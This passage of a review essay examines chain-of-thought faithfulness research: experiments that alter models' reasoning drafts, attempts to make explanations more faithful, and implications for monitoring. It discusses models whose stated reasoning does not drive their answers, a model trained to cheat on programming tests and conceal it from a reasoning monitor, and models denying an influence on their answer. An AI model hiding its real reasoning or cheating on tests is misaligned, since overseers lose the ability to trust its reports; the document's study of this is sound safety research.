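On the harder questions, most models gave a different answer about 30% of the time when they wrote a fresh explanation first instead of answering immediately. The explanation that users see is therefore partly new reasoning, which someone who monitored only the draft would miss. In one case, QwQ's draft ended with B, and the model answered B when it had to reply immediately but argued for A when it could explain itself first.

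The last column is harder to interpret. QwQ usually ignored the altered ending, but the rest of its draft still supported the original answer, so it was reasonable to keep that answer despite one contrary sentence. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior can improve accuracy, but it concerns them because a monitor that relied on the draft's stated conclusion would be wrong about the model's answer. The middle column is also ambiguous, because a model that ignored its draft completely and gave the same answer both times would score 100% on what the paper calls "draft reliance".

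The clearest comparison is between the 32B R1-Distill model and Skywork-OR1, which is the same model after more reinforcement learning. The extra training barely changed how well conclusions followed from steps, but the share of answers that matched the altered ending fell from 41% to 30% on GPQA and from 82% to 50% on MMLU.

Probing cannot show whether a model's draft reasoning affects its answer. A model that writes the same draft five times and gives the same answer each time gets a perfect agreement score, even if it would have given that answer without the draft. Altering the draft and checking whether the answer changes can show this, but it requires being able to edit the model's reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026) note in *RFEval* that companies that sell access to closed models often block such edits, so most users could not run the test themselves.

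### Later tests of reasoning models

Han and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, with 12 open models and 7,186 problems. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's draft and counted the output as faithful only if it met two conditions. The reasoning, explanation and answer had to support the same option unless the model openly identified a flaw, and the insertion had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Models did worst on code (24% faithful) and math (28%), and best on legal questions (70%).

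This definition is stricter than the one in the group's 2025 study. A model that openly rejects the flawed reasoning and keeps its original view fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The effect on the total is probably limited, since most failures came from contradictions within the output.

Han and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning lowered the scores of two model families. Olmo 3's pass rate fell from 61% after supervised training to 51% after the reinforcement learning that followed. This is compatible with the signs of improvement that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found in Olmo 3, because an explanation can help predict a model's behavior even if the model would ignore a change to its reasoning.

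Stability may still be a useful signal in some settings. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through reinforcement learning and measured how well another model could detect the influence of planted hints by reading their reasoning. Detection was usually better at points in training when a model's output was more uniform. On medical questions, the correlation between output randomness and detection was about −0.82 for the smaller model. This is better evidence for the intuition behind probing than the five-point graphs, but it compares stages of training rather than individual explanations.

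The improvement also didn't seem to come from answers that depended more on the reasoning. When detection improved, the models' answers tended to place less attention on the reasoning and more on the question, where attention is the weight a model's internal calculations give to earlier text. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, so the researchers also altered the drafts, as in the 2025 study. The two measures agreed on most tasks for the larger model, but for the smaller one they agreed on math and often diverged on general questions, so reasoning that looked easier to monitor did not always determine the answer.

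## Attempts to make written reasoning more faithful

In June 2024, Ley and colleagues moved from measuring faithfulness to trying to improve it. They tested versions of the three remedies the group had proposed in February: worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and intervention inside the model. They concluded that none worked reliably.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of questions. AQuA contains algebra word problems, LogiQA tests deductive reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. They scored each chain of thought by early answering, so a high score means that the model reached its final answer only after being given most of the reasoning.

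### Learning from examples

In-context learning places worked examples in the prompt without changing the model. Ley and colleagues used examples that each contained a question, along with a chain of thought and an answer that the model had written earlier. They hoped that a model shown faithful reasoning would write more of it. They also tried fine-tuning, which trained the model further on examples of the same kind. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama but not GPT-4, because errors in OpenAI's system kept them from using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.

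The researchers varied three things when selecting examples. For each question, they generated either a single chain of thought or ten, of which they kept only the highest-scoring. They then either chose examples at random from across the questions (or used all of them, for fine-tuning) or chose only those with the highest scores. Finally, they either kept examples with wrong answers or removed them. This gave eight selections for each method. The table compares them with plain chain-of-thought prompting, which uses no examples.

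| Model and dataset | Accuracy, plain prompting | Faithfulness, plain prompting | Faithfulness, examples in prompt | Faithfulness, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AQuA | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.52 | |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.21–0.28 | |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04–0.11 | |
| GPT-3.5, AQuA | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.60–0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40–0.47 | 0.43–0.51 |
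| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Llama, AQuA | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.43–0.48 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.24–0.31 |

Ley and colleagues report that adding examples to the prompt raised faithfulness in almost every case but often lowered accuracy. Most of the increases are too small to distinguish from noise. Only 12 of the 72 comparisons with plain prompting reach p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about four. Six of the 12 come from GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the faithfulness score never rose above 0.11.

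The drop in accuracy is clearest in those same six cases, where GPT-4 fell from 90% to between 81% and 89%. The way the score works may explain this. GPT-4 did as well on TruthfulQA without reasoning as with it, and when a model's first answer is right nine times out of ten, reasoning that changes more answers will mostly replace right ones with wrong ones. Across all 72 comparisons, accuracy rose with the examples in 47 and fell in 22.

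Choosing high-scoring examples instead of random ones made little difference, although Ley and colleagues write that the high-scoring ones worked better. Their tables contain 36 pairs of results that differ only in this choice, and the high-scoring examples did better in 17, worse in 13 and equally well in six.

One possible reason is that the highest scores go to questions the model could answer only after working through them. Choosing the top scorers may therefore favor hard questions, and the reasoning for those is not necessarily more faithful. Keeping the best of ten attempts at the same question avoids this problem, but it did not produce consistent gains either.

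### Mixed results from fine-tuning

The clearest improvement came on LogiQA, where fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the highest-scoring examples raised its faithfulness from 0.40 to 0.51. Fine-tuning on every example raised it to 0.49, so most of the gain came from training on the model's own reasoning about logic questions, whether or not that reasoning had scored well. On AQuA, none of the eight selections of examples changed GPT-3.5's score significantly.

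As a baseline, Ley and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on correct answers with no reasoning attached. This version scored 0.65 for faithfulness on LogiQA, far above the 0.43 to 0.48 of the versions trained on chains of thought. Training without examples of reasoning is unlikely to teach a model to describe its reasoning accurately, so this result casts doubt on the measure as much as on the method.

Ley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make a model's reasoning on TruthfulQA more faithful but lowers accuracy by about 20%. That figure matches the gap between Llama trained on chains of thought and Llama trained on correct answers alone, which was 75% accurate. The most faithful version, which scored 0.31 for faithfulness, was 55% accurate, close to the original Llama's 56%.

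### Editing activations

The third method changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. Ley and colleagues adapted it from earlier work that had made models more truthful. It requires access to a model's internals, so they used it only on Llama.

They worked with attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on the words before it. For each head in each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the head's activations (its internal values) and predicts whether the chain of thought will score above or below the median for faithfulness. Some heads predicted this much better than others. The researchers selected the best two, four or eight and shifted their output whenever the model ran:

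new output = usual output + strength × direction × spread

The direction is the one along which the probe best separates high-scoring from low-scoring cases. The spread is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, which keeps the shift in proportion to the head's normal variation. The strength was 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

No combination of strength and number of heads improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both AQuA and TruthfulQA. The gains in faithfulness over Llama's baselines, 0.627 on AQuA and 0.232 on TruthfulQA, were not significant. The best settings also differed between datasets, so settings tuned on one dataset would not carry over to another.

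A probe could predict early answering scores from a head that was unrelated to faithfulness. The probes may have instead detected when a question was difficult for Llama. If so, shifting a head in the direction a probe found would not make the written reasoning a more accurate description of how Llama reached its answer.

### Whether more accurate models are less faithful

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models on every dataset and had the lowest faithfulness scores. Ley and colleagues summarize this as "More accurate LLMs are less faithful", and suggest that human feedback may have trained GPT-4 to favor coherence. They also give the simpler explanation that GPT-4 could often answer correctly without reasoning, which produces a low score by definition.

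The simpler explanation is enough to account for the pattern. A low score, like GPT-4's zero on the sum of five primes, shows that the model did not need its written steps, but it does not show that those steps are an inaccurate description of what the model does.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), published four months before the hardness study, had already raised this objection. The researchers measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Small models' answers can depend on the order of the options, so they can change after reasoning even if the reasoning had no influence, which makes the models look more faithful than they are. After the researchers corrected for this, measured unfaithfulness rose almost linearly with accuracy. They rejected the conclusion that better models explain themselves less faithfully, and warned against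 using such changes in answers to measure faithfulness at all. Ley and colleagues' scoring is finer because it uses probabilities and partial chains, but it has no such correction.

Later comparisons have also found that this family of measures disagrees with other evidence. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay (2026) compared a standard measure that removes reasoning steps with people's judgments of which chains were unfaithful. The two were negatively correlated, so chains that people considered unfaithful tended to score as more faithful on the measure. People's judgments are a doubtful standard for faithfulness, but the same reversal appeared in a set of chains labeled using planted hints instead.

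A possible reason is that, in Angdembay's data, 69% of the chains that people marked as unfaithful led to wrong answers. A measure that gives low scores whenever the model could have answered correctly without the chain will mostly penalize correct answers, so it will miss many of these cases. Flagging every wrong answer identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any purpose-built measure.

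Different tests can also disagree about the same text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applied other tests, including one that replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler, to chains of thought that had failed to mention a planted hint. Many of the chains passed. Ley and colleagues used only one test, so a method that made explanations more accurate without making the answer depend more on them would have appeared to fail.

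### Models that need less written reasoning

This problem with early answering grows as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means better pretraining (the initial learning from text). Some changes to a model's architecture also make it better at solving problems without a chain of thought.

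In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures.

Early answering scores will therefore tend to fall on any fixed set of questions with each new generation of models, even if the models describe their reasoning as accurately as before. A falling score would still be a problem for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because a model that does not need its written steps can write almost anything without making its answers worse. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling the content of their chains of thought. Its researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models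 become more intelligent.

### The meaning of "hardness"

In theoretical computer science, a hardness result is usually a proof that no efficient method can solve a problem, often under some assumption. The title of the 2024 study uses "hardness" more loosely, since Ley and colleagues ran experiments and did not prove any limit on what is possible. They tried in-context learning on three models, fine-tuning on two and activation editing on one, and judged all three methods by one measure.

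The experiments were also small. Judging by the error margins, they used about 100 test questions per dataset, too few to detect modest improvements. Llama's baseline accuracy on AQuA is 0.49 in the activation editing experiment and 0.43 in the tables for the other two methods, a difference as large as many of the effects being studied.

Ley and colleagues describe an "inherent difficulty" in getting faithful reasoning from language models. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that imitating high-scoring examples and shifting a few attention heads did not help these models much. Imitation may have been a poor method because the same explanation can be true of one model and false of another. A model can copy the style of a faithful explanation without accurately describing its own reasoning.

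### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Companies usually fine-tune models to improve them at some task, without considering faithfulness. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju examined how this affects the models' written reasoning in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (November 2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, commonsense reading questions or grade-school math. Except in math, the training examples contained only questions and answers, as is common in practice.

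After fine-tuning, all three models were less accurate at math when they reasoned step by step. Accuracy also fell in many other cases, and it fell most in Llama, the smallest model. Fine-tuned Llama often wrote visibly poorer reasoning than before. Lobo and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task and so lose less of their general ability.

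Lobo and colleagues measured faithfulness by cutting chains of thought short, as in early answering, replacing later steps with filler, or having another model reword them. If the answer stays the same after cutting or filler, they count the reasoning as less faithful. If it stays the same after rewording, they count the reasoning as more faithful, since the answer seems to depend on the argument and not on the exact words. But a model that ignored its reasoning completely would also pass the rewording test.

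Fine-tuning lowered faithfulness on average across the four datasets. The drop tended to be larger for smaller models trained on tasks that need little reasoning. A drop makes sense, because training on bare answers rewards a model for going straight from question to answer. Part of it may even be reasonable, since a model that has begun to write worse reasoning does better to ignore it.

In the hardness study, by contrast, Llama's early answering scores rose after it trained on bare answers, from 0.61 to 0.68 on AQuA and from 0.41 to 0.65 on LogiQA. The two results can both be right because the datasets and training settings were different, but together they suggest that neither supports a general rule about fine-tuning and faithfulness. Lobo and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, so their study doesn't show how human feedback affects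 faithfulness.

### Rewarding faithful explanations directly

Ley and colleagues showed models examples of what faithful reasoning might look like. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues at University College London and Imperial College London instead rewarded a model when its explanation matched its own behavior. Their aim also differed, because the model wrote its explanation after its answer. They wanted the explanation to name the factors that had affected the answer, whether or not the answer depended on the explanation.

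In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and suppose that the model's answer changes to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should then mention the added word. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

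The training reward follows directly from this:

- The model receives 1 if the inserted text changed its answer and the explanation mentions it.
- It also receives 1 if the text changed nothing and the explanation does not mention it.
- Otherwise it receives 0.

For each question, the model writes 16 explanations, and reinforcement learning makes those with higher rewards more likely. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half the possible reward.

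Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two kinds of insertion: a random word, usually an adverb, and an opinion in favor of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. In the table, "familiar tasks" are unseen questions from the two training datasets, and "new tasks" are from two other datasets.

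| Inserted text | Model | Familiar tasks, before and after training | New tasks, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06, 0.61 | 0.05, 0.69 |
| Opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04, 0.66 | 0.01, 0.25 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05, 0.54 | −0.07, 0.07 |

On familiar tasks, these gains are far larger than any in the 2024 study, although the two measures are not comparable. On new tasks, the models improved mainly at acknowledging the influence of an opinion. Those opinions came from the same short list of phrases in every dataset, so the models may have learned to recognize particular wording. Random words have no such pattern, and the improvement in acknowledging their influence almost disappeared on new tasks.

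Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve results on the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight one exception, a score of 0.178 for Llama, which they take as a sign that the model had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. They write that this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, but their results table gives that case a score of only 0.057 and lists 0.178 for the reverse. Their argument depends on the version in the text, because they reason that training on random words forces a model to learn something more abstract than a phrase.

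The researchers' method of detecting mentions may also exaggerate the gains. One question describes a model posing as a soccer player and asks whether it follows that "A model is smilingly doing a shoot". The word "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the description did not mention smiling. That is a fair account of the word's influence, but the researchers' software searched for "smilingly" and recorded no mention. After training on opinions, Qwen gave the same reason but used the exact word, so the software counted it as a mention. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from quoting the question more literally, although the researchers found no general increase in copying.

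The researchers also identified which insertions mattered by testing each model before training, and did not check how much its decisions had changed by the end. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives readers less information.

A separate experiment supports the choice of reward by showing that being able to detect an influence was not enough to make a model report it. Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to say yes or no to whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models improved at this on familiar tasks, but they still left the influence out when asked to explain themselves, and sometimes stated that the word had made no difference.

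Other researchers have since made progress toward the 2024 study's original goal of reasoning that affects the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought when it makes the model's output more likely than other chains for the same question would. No monitor judges the text, so the model can't learn to evade a particular monitor, unlike in Google's accidental training run. They tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterward, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. In models without such a defect, the reasoning affected the final answer more often after the training. The reward still does not require a true account of how the model reached its output, because a chain of thought that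 only stated the answer would also make that answer more likely.
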